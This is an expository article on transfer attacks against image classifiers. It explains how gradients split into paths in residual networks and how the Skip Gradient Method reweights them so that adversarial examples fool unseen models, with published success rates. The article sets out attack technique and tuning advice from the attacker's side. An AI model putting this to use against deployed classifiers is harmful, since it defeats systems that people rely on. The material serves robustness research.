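# Skip connections, residual gradients and the transferability of adversarial examples

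## Transfer attacks and residual networks

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. With images, the change can be so small that a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported such images for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that an image altered to fool one network would often fool another, even one with a different number of layers or one trained on entirely different images. This is usually called transferability.

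How often an adversarial example transfers depends on how the attacker computes the change and on the architecture of the network used to compute it. Residual networks are very deep classifiers in which a skip connection bypasses each small group of layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Skip Connections Matter* that adversarial examples made on such networks transfer far more often if the attacker gives the skip connections more weight than the layers they bypass.

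Attackers rarely have the parameters of the classifier they want to fool. They can send it many queries to estimate how its output responds to small changes in the input, but Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* that this is inefficient and may reveal the attack. A transfer attack needs no queries. The attacker makes adversarial examples on a surrogate model, whose parameters are known, and tries them on the separately trained target model. The white-box success rate is the share of examples that fool the surrogate ("white-box" because the attacker can see its inner workings), and the transfer success rate is the share that fool the target. In an untargeted attack, the usual kind in this literature, any wrong label counts as a success.

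Researchers mostly measure these rates on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and start from photographs that the networks classify correctly, though the selection differs slightly between papers. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, used 1,000 photographs that all seven of their networks, surrogates and targets alike, classified correctly. Wu and colleagues used 5,000 that all their surrogates classified correctly. A target may misclassify some of these without any attack, so their transfer success rates may start above zero. This baseline is the same for every attack on a given target, so it affects comparisons between attacks within one paper less than comparisons between papers.

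An attacker may change every pixel value in an image by up to a fixed limit, ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and most studies of transfer from residual networks set ε to 16, about 6 per cent of the range. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had already kept ε to 16 or less in most of their experiments, because people perceive a change of that size as slight noise, if they perceive it at all.

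### Gradient-sign attacks

Engineers train a network by adjusting its parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which does this in one step:

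x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

Here x is the original picture as a list of pixel values, x′ is the altered picture, y is the correct label and f is the surrogate. The loss ℓ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. The gradient ∇ₓℓ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each rate, so FGSM moves every pixel value up or down by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

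Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes have such a large effect. A linear unit with weights w outputs w·x + w·η for the altered picture, where x is the original picture and η is the change. If the attacker chooses η = ε · sign(w), every term in w·η is positive, and the output grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. For a colour picture 299 pixels square, n is about 268,000, so changes too small to see individually add up to a large change in the output.

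A deep network is only roughly linear around a given picture, and a single long step can go astray. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step at a smaller size, in what they called the basic iterative method (BIM; some papers write I-FGSM):

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, x₀ is the original, and α is the step size. Π moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to that limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same formula. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from many random starting points within the limit. PGD also allows larger steps than BIM. Wu and colleagues take ten steps of 2 units each, which could change a pixel value by 20 units if Π did not limit the change to 16.

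Researchers usually compare a new transfer attack with some refinements of this loop. Dong and colleagues proposed momentum (MI), which steps along a running sum of the gradients so far to keep a steadier direction. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses diverse inputs (DI), randomly resizing and padding the picture before about half of the gradient computations, much as engineers vary training images to keep a network from memorising them. Translation invariance (TI), as Wu and colleagues describe it, blurs the gradient with a fixed kernel, which amounts to a weighted sum of the gradients for many slightly shifted copies of the picture.

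### Why success on the surrogate does not carry over

An iterated attack almost never fails on its own surrogate. Dong and colleagues made examples on the image classifier Inception-v3 and tested them on its successor, Inception-v4. With one step of FGSM, 72.3 per cent of the examples fooled the surrogate and 28.2 per cent fooled the target. With ten smaller steps, the success rate rose to 100.0 per cent on the surrogate but fell to 22.8 per cent on the target. The success rate on the target fell gradually as the number of steps increased from one to ten.

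A perturbation that fools the surrogate but not the target is usually said to overfit the surrogate. The attacker fits the perturbation to one surrogate much as an engineer fits a network to a training set, and the perturbation comes to depend on features of that surrogate that the target lacks. Dong and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Networks trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes, but near any given picture each network may also have some regions where it alone gives a wrong label. Small greedy steps that increase the surrogate's loss easily end in such a region, where the target still classifies the picture correctly.

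When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points around the same picture, it reached many different end points, roughly as far apart as random points would be, with nearly the same loss at each. Their networks classified handwritten digits and very small photographs, so the result may not hold in detail for ImageNet. If it does, the attacker cannot tell from the surrogate's loss which end points will transfer.

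Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by arguing that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. To a first approximation, a perturbation η raises a network's loss by the dot product of η with that network's gradient. An example made on the surrogate will therefore tend to harm the target whenever η also has a large enough positive dot product with the target's gradient. This should happen often, because networks trained on the same task learn similar functions. Such shared directions can coexist with the exceptional regions that Dong and colleagues describe, since a perturbation may contain one part that raises the loss of many networks and another that raises only the surrogate's loss. An attack that follows the surrogate's gradient will include both parts.

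The early measurements by Szegedy and colleagues fit such a mixture. They used small networks for handwritten digits and a different, optimisation-based attack. Examples made on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units always fooled that network, and 6.6 per cent of them also fooled one with layers of 200 units. When the larger network was used to make the examples, with changes of about the same size, 20.3 per cent fooled the smaller one. Larger random noise fooled neither network. Transfer was therefore partial and depended on which network served as the surrogate.

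Overfitting in the strict sense, where additional steps make transfer worse, is less general than the word suggests. Even in the results of Dong and colleagues the iterated attack transfers slightly better than the single step from Inception-v4 to Inception-v3 (35.8 per cent against 32.7). With a residual network as the surrogate, Wu and colleagues obtained these success rates, in per cent:

| Attack made on ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 itself | DenseNet-201 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 |
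|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 71.5 | 37.5 | 42.0 | 25.7 |
| PGD, ten steps | 99.9 | 51.5 | 45.0 | 26.6 |

The additional steps don't lower the attack's success rate on any of these targets, and they raise it considerably on DenseNet-201. The gap persists, however, since nearly every PGD example fools ResNet-152 but only about a quarter fool Inception-v3.

Part of that gap is avoidable. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, who set ε to 15, the plain iterated attack on another version of ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 with 20.8 per cent of its examples. Diverse inputs raised this to 53.8 per cent, while the white-box success rate stayed at about 99 per cent. The surrogate's gradients evidently contained more transferable information than the plain attack used. However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that the benefit of such input transformations disappears when the surrogate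 is robust (trained to resist adversarial examples), and that resizing does most of the harm.

### Inside the surrogate

Wu and colleagues observe that momentum, diverse inputs and translation invariance all treat the surrogate as a single component. The attacker feeds it an image, computes a gradient, and smooths or averages the result, ignoring the route by which the gradient reached the input. A residual network has many such routes because of the way its blocks are built.

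A residual block turns its input z, an array of numbers that earlier layers have computed from the image, into z + f(z). The residual branch, f, consists of a few layers with learned parameters. The skip connection carries z past these layers, unchanged or nearly so, and the block then adds it to f(z). A ResNet is a long stack of these blocks. The number in a name such as ResNet-152 is the number of layers with learned parameters.

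Before skip connections, adding layers to a network eventually increased its errors, even on the images it had trained on. This was surprising because the added layers could in principle have just copied their input. But ordinary layers are hard to train to copy. A residual block makes copying easy because it adds its input z to the output of its layers, f(z), and so returns z if f(z) is zero. Each block then only has to learn a correction to its input, and Wu and colleagues say that skip connections help preserve low-level features (edges and textures, for example) as the network deepens.

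VGG19 is a plain chain of 19 layers with no skip connections. In each dense block of a DenseNet, every layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in the block, concatenated instead of added as in a ResNet. Because of these extra links, Wu and colleagues count about 30 times as many usable skip connections in DenseNet-201 as in ResNet-152. Inception-v3 has no skip connections, but its blocks contain parallel routes of unequal length. Wang and colleagues describe a basic block with four routes: a single convolutional layer, a pooling step followed by one convolutional layer, and chains of two and three convolutional layers. They write the block's output as the sum of the four results, whereas the original design concatenates them. The difference is small for an attacker, because the gradient returns along all four routes either way.

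That last point holds for every link in every one of these networks. Software computes the gradient by backpropagation: it starts from the loss and works back towards the picture, and at each layer it multiplies what has arrived so far by that layer's own derivative. Where a value fed into two places on the way forward, two contributions come back, and the software adds them. For a residual block with output z′ = z + f(z), the chain rule gives

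∂ℓ/∂z = ∂ℓ/∂z′ · (1 + ∂f/∂z)

The 1 (strictly an identity matrix, since z is an array) comes from the skip connection, which passes the gradient back unchanged. This is partly why the early layers of a very deep ResNet still receive a usable training signal. The term ∂f/∂z comes from the residual branch and depends on the parameters that this particular surrogate learned. In a network with many blocks, the gradient that reaches the input image is a sum over a very large number of paths, each of which goes through either the skip connection or the residual branch at every block.

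The true gradient weights these contributions by the chain rule, which is the right weighting for raising the surrogate's loss, at least for a small step. But the attacker wants to raise the loss of a target whose gradient is unavailable, and the surrogate's weighting is not necessarily the best one for that. The attacker can change it, as Wu and colleagues do in their Skip Gradient Method by shrinking the term ∂f/∂z. Whether a new weighting helps depends on which of these links carry gradient directions that other models share.

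## How gradients split into paths in a residual network

Take three residual blocks in a row, with outputs z₁ = z₀ + f₁(z₀), z₂ = z₁ + f₂(z₁) and z₃ = z₂ + f₃(z₂). Let J₁, J₂ and J₃ stand for the derivatives of the three residual branches, ∂f₁/∂z₀, ∂f₂/∂z₁ and ∂f₃/∂z₂. Each block contributes one factor to the chain rule, and Wu and colleagues write the gradient as

∂ℓ/∂z₀ = ∂ℓ/∂z₃ · (1 + J₃)(1 + J₂)(1 + J₁)

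Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms:

1 + (J₁ + J₂ + J₃) + (J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂) + J₃J₂J₁

Every term is one path from z₃ back to z₀. The 1 is the path of length 0, which takes all three skip connections. Three paths pass through one residual branch, three pass through two, and one passes through all three. The J's are matrices, so their order matters, and each product keeps the order of the blocks.

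With L blocks there are L factors and 2^L paths, since a path has two options at each block. The number of paths of length k is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of L, so path lengths follow a binomial distribution centred on L/2. ResNet-152 has 50 residual blocks and therefore about 10¹⁵ paths. Backpropagation adds up all the paths in a single backward pass by multiplying by one factor at a time, without listing them.

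A similar shortcut separates the paths by length. *Transforming Rank* (2026) uses the fact that a path of length k through the first m blocks has only two possible forms. Either it skips block m and already had length k, or it takes the branch of block m and had length k − 1 before. If Sₖ(m) is the sum of all paths of length k through the first m blocks, then

Sₖ(m) = Sₖ(m − 1) + Jₘ Sₖ₋₁(m − 1)

### Paths, branches and layers

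A residual branch belongs to one block and usually contains two or three layers, whereas a path runs through the whole stack of blocks. ResNet-152 has 50 branches of three layers each, plus the first convolution and the classifier, for a total of 152 layers. A path of length 10 passes through 10 of these branches, and therefore through 30 of the 150 branch layers.

Each branch lies on half of all the paths, so an attacker who weakens the gradient through one branch of ResNet-152 weakens it along 2⁴⁹ paths at once.

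The term "residual gradient" has two unrelated meanings in papers on transfer. Wu and colleagues use it for the gradient that returns through residual branches, that is, for the J terms above. Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*, a paper at the computer vision conference ICCV, use it for a difference between gradients at different steps of the attack. Let g be the current gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, e a running average from earlier steps, and θ a number between 0 and 1. They first form a reference gradient M and then subtract it from g:

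M = θe + (1 − θ)g

residual gradient = g − M = θ(g − e)

The result shows how much the current gradient differs from the earlier ones. The attack takes a short step against this direction to a nearby point, then uses the loss there to move the image towards a region where the loss is high and flat. Both g and e come from ordinary backpropagation through the whole surrogate, with every path at its normal weight. Peng and colleagues even run the attack on Inception-v3, which has no residual branches.

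### How much gradient each path length carries

The binomial distribution gives the number of paths of each length but not the size of their gradients. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured these sizes in a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. More than 95 per cent of the paths in this network pass through 19 to 35 branches.

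They ran a batch of training images forward through the whole network, then chose k of its 54 blocks at random for the backward pass. They let the gradient through only the residual branch in those k blocks and only the skip connection in the rest, so it reached the input along a single path of length k. They took 1,000 measurements for each length and found that the size of the gradient fell roughly exponentially as k increased.

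They then multiplied the average gradient size at each path length by the number of paths of that length. By this estimate, almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, which make up only 0.45 per cent of all paths. Since each branch has two layers, these paths are 10 to 34 layers deep.

The decay must be steep to outweigh the far greater number of medium-length paths. Suppose every branch multiplies the gradient by the same factor r. The total gradient from paths of length k is then proportional to rᵏ times the number of such paths. This again gives a binomial distribution, but centred on L·r/(1 + r). The factor r would have to be about 0.26 for the centre to fall at 11 of 54 branches, the middle of the range that Veit and colleagues found.

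One step in this calculation is open to question. Multiplying an average size by a number of paths treats all their gradients as if they pointed the same way. But gradients are vectors and can partly cancel, so the product is only an upper limit. If the directions were random, the sum would grow with the square root of the number of paths, and with r at 0.26 the peak would move from 11 branches to about 3. *Transforming Rank* compares the magnitudes for each length and puts the largest at length 3 for ordinary branches. It moves to length 0 when every branch is multiplied by 1/√L or 1/L. (The decay factor in the Skip Gradient Method makes a similar change, but only on the way back.)

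Veit and colleagues also tested whether training needs the long paths. They trained a new 54-block network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch, so that path lengths centred on 11.5. Its test error was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 per cent for the network trained in full, a difference that was not statistically significant. A network can evidently learn the task without long paths, but the long paths in a normally trained network may still be useful to an attacker.

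Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, repeated the gradient measurement on other networks. Gradients were much smaller on long paths than on short ones in another 110-layer ResNet and in ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. This matters for transfer attacks because they often use ResNet-152 as the surrogate. In the paper's own wider network, which has only 17 blocks, gradient size varied less with path length. That network also had a lower ImageNet error than ResNet-152 (19.2 per cent against 21.8), so a residual network can classify well without most of its gradient flowing along relatively short paths.

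### Whether the paths form an ensemble

An ensemble is usually a group of separately trained models whose outputs are averaged or put to a vote. Veit and colleagues argued that the paths of a residual network behave like an ensemble, mainly because trained ResNets still work after considerable damage. They deleted the residual branch of one block at a time and left its skip connection in place. Only deletions in blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a noticeable effect, and even that effect was modest. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network, by contrast, reduced its accuracy to chance. They attributed the difference to the fact that a deletion leaves half of the ResNet's paths intact but breaks VGG's only path. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

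Deleting more branches raised the error smoothly, as did swapping blocks, which puts later transformations before earlier ones. The error started near 6 per cent and reached around 20 per cent with ten of the 54 branches deleted. With twenty deleted, performance dropped severely. Veit and colleagues call the drop at ten branches slight, although the error had roughly tripled.

Deleting branches removes a far larger share of long paths than of short ones. The share of paths of length x that survive the deletion of d out of n branches is C(n − d, x)/C(n, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x branches out of n. With ten of 54 branches deleted, about 34 per cent of the paths of length 5 survive, 8 per cent of those of length 11, and 0.04 per cent of those of length 27. The relatively good performance after ten deletions therefore fits the finding that long paths matter little.

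The word "ensemble" met objections from the start. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel point out that a branch is not linear, so f₂(a + b) is not f₂(a) + f₂(b). The output of two blocks is

z₀ + f₁(z₀) + f₂(z₀ + f₁(z₀))

and the last term cannot be split into one part that skipped the first branch and another that went through it. The output of L blocks is a sum of L + 1 terms, not 2^L. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted the paper by Veit and colleagues, raised the same objection but noted that the gradient does have the form of a sum over exponentially many paths. This is because backpropagation replaces each branch by its derivative at the current picture, and multiplication by a derivative is linear. An attacker works with the gradient, so the path decomposition is exact where it matters for transfer.

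Even in the gradient, paths are not separate small networks, because they share parameters and activations. All the paths through block 3 use the same J₃, which is the derivative at z₂, and z₂ depends on both earlier branches. Removing those branches would change z₂ and therefore J₃, so the gradient on a short path usually differs from the gradient of the shallow network made from the same blocks. This limits any explanation of transfer that treats short paths as shallow networks.

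In *On residual network depth*, Dherin and Munn (2025) extend the forward expansion to nonlinear branches. They multiply each branch by a number λ and expand the output in powers of λ. The first-order terms are the single branches fᵢ(z₀). The second-order terms are products fⱼ′(z₀)fᵢ(z₀), which use a linear approximation of the later branch, whereas the picture of separate networks would suggest compositions fⱼ(fᵢ(z₀)). Higher-order terms involve higher derivatives and quickly become hard to interpret. Dherin and Munn regard the result as confirming the ensemble view, in the form of a hierarchy of increasingly complex models, though they agree that the original analogy is inexact because the paths share parameters.

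The deletion results also have rival explanations. Another NIPS reviewer suggested a simpler one, that removing a branch changes little because its output is small compared with the sum of all the branches' outputs, and reported confirming this in experiments. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) proposes that successive blocks refine the same features instead of computing new ones, in which case deleting a block removes one round of refinement.

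*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers different evidence that residual networks behave as ensembles. On CIFAR-10, a 14-layer network with ten parallel branches in each block had an error of 6.42 per cent, against 6.61 per cent for a 110-layer ResNet with the same number of parameters. This shows that a shallow network can do as well as a deep one if it is wide enough, but it does not show that the deep one works as an ensemble. These disputes do not affect the expansion of the gradient, which follows from the chain rule alone.

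### Where the simple formula fails

The factor (1 + J) is correct only if the skip connection carries its input unchanged and no operation follows the addition. Real networks violate these conditions in several places.

A ResNet consists of a few stages, and the first block of a new stage usually reduces the resolution and increases the number of channels (the separate feature maps that a layer computes). The block's input then has a different shape from the branch's output, so the skip connection has to convert it, usually with a small learned convolution called a projection. The factor for such a block is K + J, where K is the derivative of the projection. *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) proves the sum over 2^L paths in this more general form. The number of paths is the same, but the gradient along a path that takes such a skip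 connection now depends on the projection's learned parameters.

In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) count two such blocks in their CIFAR networks and three in their ImageNet networks, and expect so few to have little effect. When they instead put a learned convolution on all 54 skip connections of a 110-layer ResNet, the test error rose from 6.61 to 12.22 per cent. When they halved the signal on every skip connection and left the branches unchanged, the error was above 20 per cent. The 54 halvings compound, so the path of length 0 keeps less than one part in 10¹⁶ of its gradient.

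In the original ResNet design, each block also applies a ReLU after the addition, which sets negative values to zero. The factor becomes D(1 + J), where D is a diagonal matrix with a 0 wherever z + f(z) was negative and a 1 elsewhere. Where D has a 0, no gradient passes through either the branch or the skip connection. Since z is the output of an earlier ReLU and is never negative, this happens only where f(z) is negative and larger in magnitude than z. Kaiming He and colleagues found that this truncation did little harm in a trained network of 164 layers but was more frequent with 1,000. They proposed a "pre-activation" block, which moves the ReLU into the branch so that the skip connection always passes the gradient unchanged. The 110-layer network that Veit and colleagues measured used pre-activation blocks.

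DenseNet needs a different formula because it concatenates a layer's input and output instead of adding them. The gradient arriving at the joined array has one part, g₁, for the input and another, g₂, for the output, so the layer passes back g₁ + g₂J. Unlike in a ResNet, (1 + J) can't be factored out, because the skip connection and the branch receive different parts of the incoming gradient instead of both receiving all of it.

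The gradient is still a sum over paths after this change. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) derives this sum for residual networks by adding up all routes through the graph of computations, each weighted by the product of the derivatives along its links. The chain rule gives the same kind of sum for any such graph, and a dense block of L layers again has 2^L paths. Wu and colleagues treat DenseNets as densely connected ResNets, which is sound for counting paths, though their product formula does not literally apply to DenseNets. The formula fits vision transformers better. Wang and colleagues show that each transformer block acts as two residual blocks, one whose branch is an attention layer and one whose branch is a small ordinary network, and so has four paths.

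### The path that takes every skip connection

For an attack, the gradient has to reach the picture x and not just z₀, the input to the first block. For a network with clear skip connections this adds one more factor:

∂ℓ/∂x = ∂ℓ/∂z_L · (1 + J_L) ··· (1 + J₁) · ∂z₀/∂x

Even the path of length 0 therefore passes through learned layers. It runs back from the loss through the classifier, the averaging step, the projection at the start of each new stage, and finally the stem, the convolution that first processes the picture. The order-0 term in Dherin and Munn's expansion also keeps the network's first and last parts, and if the first part is linear apart from a constant, so is the whole term.

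The path of length 0 also depends indirectly on every residual branch, because the factor ∂ℓ/∂z_L contains the surrogate's class probabilities, which the surrogate computes using all its branches. Skipping the branches in the backward pass removes only their derivatives from the product.

An attacker could remove the residual branches from the gradient and use only the path through the skip connections. Wang and colleagues observe that this lowers the success rate because so little information about the input remains, and they therefore reduce the weight of the residual branches instead.

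## The Skip Gradient Method

The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) multiplies the gradient by a decay factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, each time it passes back through a residual branch. The gradient through the skip connections keeps its full weight. For a surrogate with L residual blocks, Wu and colleagues replace the true gradient with

g_γ = ∂ℓ/∂z_L · (1 + γJ_L) ··· (1 + γJ₁) · ∂z₀/∂x

where J₁ to J_L are again the derivatives of the residual branches. An attacker can use g_γ in any attack that needs a gradient, such as FGSM or PGD. With γ = 1, the attack is the ordinary one.

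SGM leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the surrogate computes the same features, class probabilities and loss as before, and each J is still the derivative at those features. SGM changes only the weight of each product of J's in the sum. The resulting g_γ is a direction built from the same derivatives, but it is no longer the gradient of the surrogate's loss. If the attacker also shrank the branches in the forward pass, later blocks would receive inputs unlike those in training, and every J after the first would change too.

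The idea for SGM came from a small experiment on ResNet-18, which has eight residual blocks. Wu and colleagues made adversarial examples with BIM and chose whether the gradient flowed back through the skip connection or the residual branch in each of the last three blocks. Skipping the last two residual branches raised the transfer success rate on VGG19 from 52.52 to 62.10 per cent. This amounts to setting γ to 0 for those two branches, whereas SGM applies one intermediate value to every residual branch in the network.

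### How γ weights each path

Multiplying out the brackets for three blocks gives

1 + γ(J₁ + J₂ + J₃) + γ²(J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂) + γ³J₃J₂J₁

A path through k residual branches therefore has weight γᵏ. At γ = 0.2, a path through one branch has 1/5 of its usual weight, a path through two has 1/25, and the path through all three has 1/125.

Wu and colleagues say that residual gradients at lower layers (those nearer the input image) "will be reduced more times" than those at higher layers. They justify this on the grounds that the skip connections have already preserved low-level features well. But in the expansion, the decay affects all the branches equally. J₁ and J₃, for example, each lie on four paths, with weights γ, γ², γ² and γ³.

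The remark is correct for gradients at intermediate layers during backpropagation. On the path through all three branches, the gradient has been multiplied by γ once when it reaches z₂, twice at z₁ and three times at z₀, so the decay is greater at layers closer to the image. But the attack uses just the gradient at the image, where a path's weight depends only on how many branches it passes through. To weaken the lower branches more than the higher ones, an attacker would need a different γ for each block.

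SGM's factor can be rewritten as 1 + γJ = γ(1/γ + J), so shrinking the gradient through every residual branch to a fifth during backpropagation gives the same direction as enlarging the gradient through every skip connection fivefold. The two results differ only by a factor of γ per block, which does not affect a sign step.

The factor also equals (1 − γ)·1 + γ(1 + J), a weighted average of the skip connection alone and the whole block. If the attacker independently kept each branch in the backward pass with probability γ, the average gradient over these random choices would be exactly g_γ. At γ = 0.2, each backward pass would keep about 10 of the 50 branches in ResNet-152.

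### An example with two pixels

Consider a picture of two pixels, A and B, that pass through three residual blocks without influencing each other. The J's are then ordinary numbers. Suppose that the loss rises by 1 for each unit by which either output rises. For pixel A, all three branches have a derivative of 0.5. For pixel B, the derivatives are −3, 0.5 and 0.5. The contributions to the gradient, by path length, are:

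| Path length | Pixel A, γ = 1 | Pixel A, γ = 0.2 | Pixel B, γ = 1 | Pixel B, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −2.75 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.001 | −0.75 | −0.006 |
| Sum | 3.375 | 1.331 | −4.5 | 0.484 |

Pixel A's gradient shrinks by more than half, but it stays positive. FGSM and PGD use only its sign, so SGM moves pixel A exactly as the ordinary attack does. Pixel B's gradient goes from −4.5 to 0.484, so the attack raises this pixel instead of lowering it.

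Pixel B's gradient is (1 − 3γ)(1 + 0.5γ)². The squared factor is always positive, so the sign flips only when γ is below 1/3. At γ = 0.5 the gradient is about −0.78, and the attack still lowers the pixel. A single step of SGM differs from the ordinary step only at pixels where the short and long paths contribute gradients of opposite sign and the new weights reverse the sign of their sum. Later steps can differ at other pixels too, because they start from a different image.

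The flip weakens the attack on the surrogate. To a first approximation, moving each pixel by one unit in the ordinary direction raises the surrogate's loss by 3.375 + 4.5 = 7.875. Moving in the SGM direction changes the loss by 3.375 − 4.5 = −1.125, a slight decrease. A real picture has many thousands of pixels, and the J's are matrices that mix them, so a few flips need not cancel the increase from the rest of the step.

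The gradient also becomes a less reliable approximation of how the loss changes over longer steps. When Wu and colleagues compared one-step SGM with FGSM on the surrogates, SGM fooled them more often at every ε tested except those below 2. They argue that the true gradient is the best direction only for very small steps, since the loss changes shape further from the original image. In the ten-step attack, SGM fooled the surrogate ResNet-152 with 99.87 per cent of its examples, almost the same as ordinary PGD's 99.91 per cent.

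### The shift towards shorter paths

In ResNet-152, the gradient from paths of length k depends on the number of those paths as well as on γᵏ. There is one path of length 0 and about 10¹⁴ of length 25, so a group of paths can still supply much of the gradient even when γᵏ heavily weakens each one.

In the simple model used earlier, every branch multiplies the gradient by a factor r and nothing cancels. Decay replaces r with γr, so the mean path length becomes 50·γr/(1 + γr).

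With r = 1, the mean path length falls from 25 without decay to 16.7 at γ = 0.5 and 8.3 at γ = 0.2. But r = 1 probably overstates the importance of long paths. The measurements that Veit and colleagues made on a smaller network corresponded to r of about 0.26, and although ResNet-152 may differ, that value gives a second set of figures:

| γ | Mean length, r = 1 | Mean length, r = 0.26 | Share of the path of length 0, r = 0.26 |
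|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10.3 | 0.001% |
| 0.6 | 18.8 | 6.7 | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 28% |

Real gradients partly cancel, so these means show only the direction and rough size of the shift. With either value of r, most of the gradient at γ = 0.2 still passes through at least one residual branch. SGM at that setting is therefore very different from an attack that uses only the skip connections.

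### Applying the factor in software

Software can apply γ at any one point along a branch, because scaling the gradient before or after multiplying it by a layer's derivative gives the same result. It can leave the forward pass unchanged by computing the branch's output as γf(z) + (1 − γ)c, where c is a copy of f(z) treated as a constant. The sum equals f(z), but its derivative is γJ.

This takes one extra multiplication per value at each branch and no additional pass through the network, so Wu and colleagues count SGM as having no computational overhead. In the first stage of ResNet-152, a typical branch uses about 70,000 multiplications for each position in the image, and scaling its 256 output values adds 256 more. The many skip connections of a DenseNet also add little computation, because SGM needs to scale the gradient only once per layer, however many links lead into that layer.

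The blocks whose factor is not simply (1 + J) need matching adjustments. With a ReLU after the addition, D(1 + J) becomes D(1 + γJ), and γ does not affect which values the ReLU blocks.

Where a projection replaces the unchanged skip connection, the natural extension is K + γJ, which keeps the projection K at full weight. If the attacker treated the projection as a learned layer and shrank it too, the factor would be γ(K + J), and γ would scale the gradient at that block without changing its direction. For a DenseNet layer, the same reasoning gives g₁ + γg₂J, so a path through k layers of a dense block again has weight γᵏ.

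Wang and colleagues later extended SGM to networks without skip connections by counting layers instead of branches. They multiply the gradient by γ at every ReLU in the backward pass, both in Inception-v3 and in P-DARTS, a network designed by automatic search. Each convolutional layer in Inception-v3 has its own ReLU, so a path through three convolutional layers of a block gets weight γ³, and a path through one gets γ.

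Using that shortcut on ResNet-152 would change the method. Each branch has three convolutional layers but only two ReLUs, since the third ReLU comes after the addition. Applying γ at both would multiply the branch's gradient by γ². To match the formula for g_γ, the attacker would have to apply √γ at each of the two and nothing at the third. Applying γ at the third would be harmless, however, because it would scale the branch and the skip connection equally.

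The size of g_γ matters little in most attacks, although decay can reduce it by several orders of magnitude. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, and the momentum attack first divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values. Size can matter when the attacker sums gradients from several surrogates, because a surrogate with stronger decay may contribute less to the total.

### Choosing γ

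Wu and colleagues varied γ from 0.1 to 1.0 in ten-step attacks on VGG19, Inception-v3 and SENet-154, a network that learns how strongly to weight its channels. With ResNet surrogates, transfer kept improving as γ fell to 0.2, while with DenseNet surrogates the best value was about 0.5. Examples crafted on ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 26.6 per cent of the time without decay, 44.8 per cent at γ = 0.5 and 57.2 per cent at γ = 0.2.

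Wu and colleagues suggest that ResNets need a stronger penalty on the residual branches than DenseNets do to bring out the more transferable gradients in the skip connections. This describes how the two architectures differ more than it explains why.

In their extended study, Wang and colleagues swept γ for six surrogates. Transfer from ResNet-50 again peaked at about 0.2, and transfer from Inception-v3 at about 0.6. They used 0.6 for all surrogates in their main experiments, as a compromise between architectures, and 0.8 when they attacked several surrogates together. Their main ResNet results therefore use a weaker decay than the best one they found, and are not directly comparable with the 2020 results at γ = 0.2.

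Both papers conclude that the best γ depends mainly on the surrogate and is much the same for different targets. An attacker who has no access to the target can therefore tune γ against another model. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the attacker makes adversarial examples on DenseNet-201 and finds that a γ of 0.5 works best against VGG19. The same value also works best against SENet-154.

The attacker still needs a second model for this test. The success rate on the surrogate is close to 100 per cent with or without decay, so it gives almost no guidance.

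In Appendix F of the extended paper, Wang and colleagues write that the best γ depends more on the target than on the surrogate. This reverses the claim in their main text, although they present it as the same finding. It is almost certainly a slip, because they then recommend tuning γ on a known target to attack an unknown one, which would make little sense if each target needed its own value.

The best γ evidently depends on the type of attack as well as the surrogate. Wu and colleagues used 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets with PGD, but 0.5 and 0.7 with FGSM. An attacker who changes from ten steps to one should probably tune γ again.

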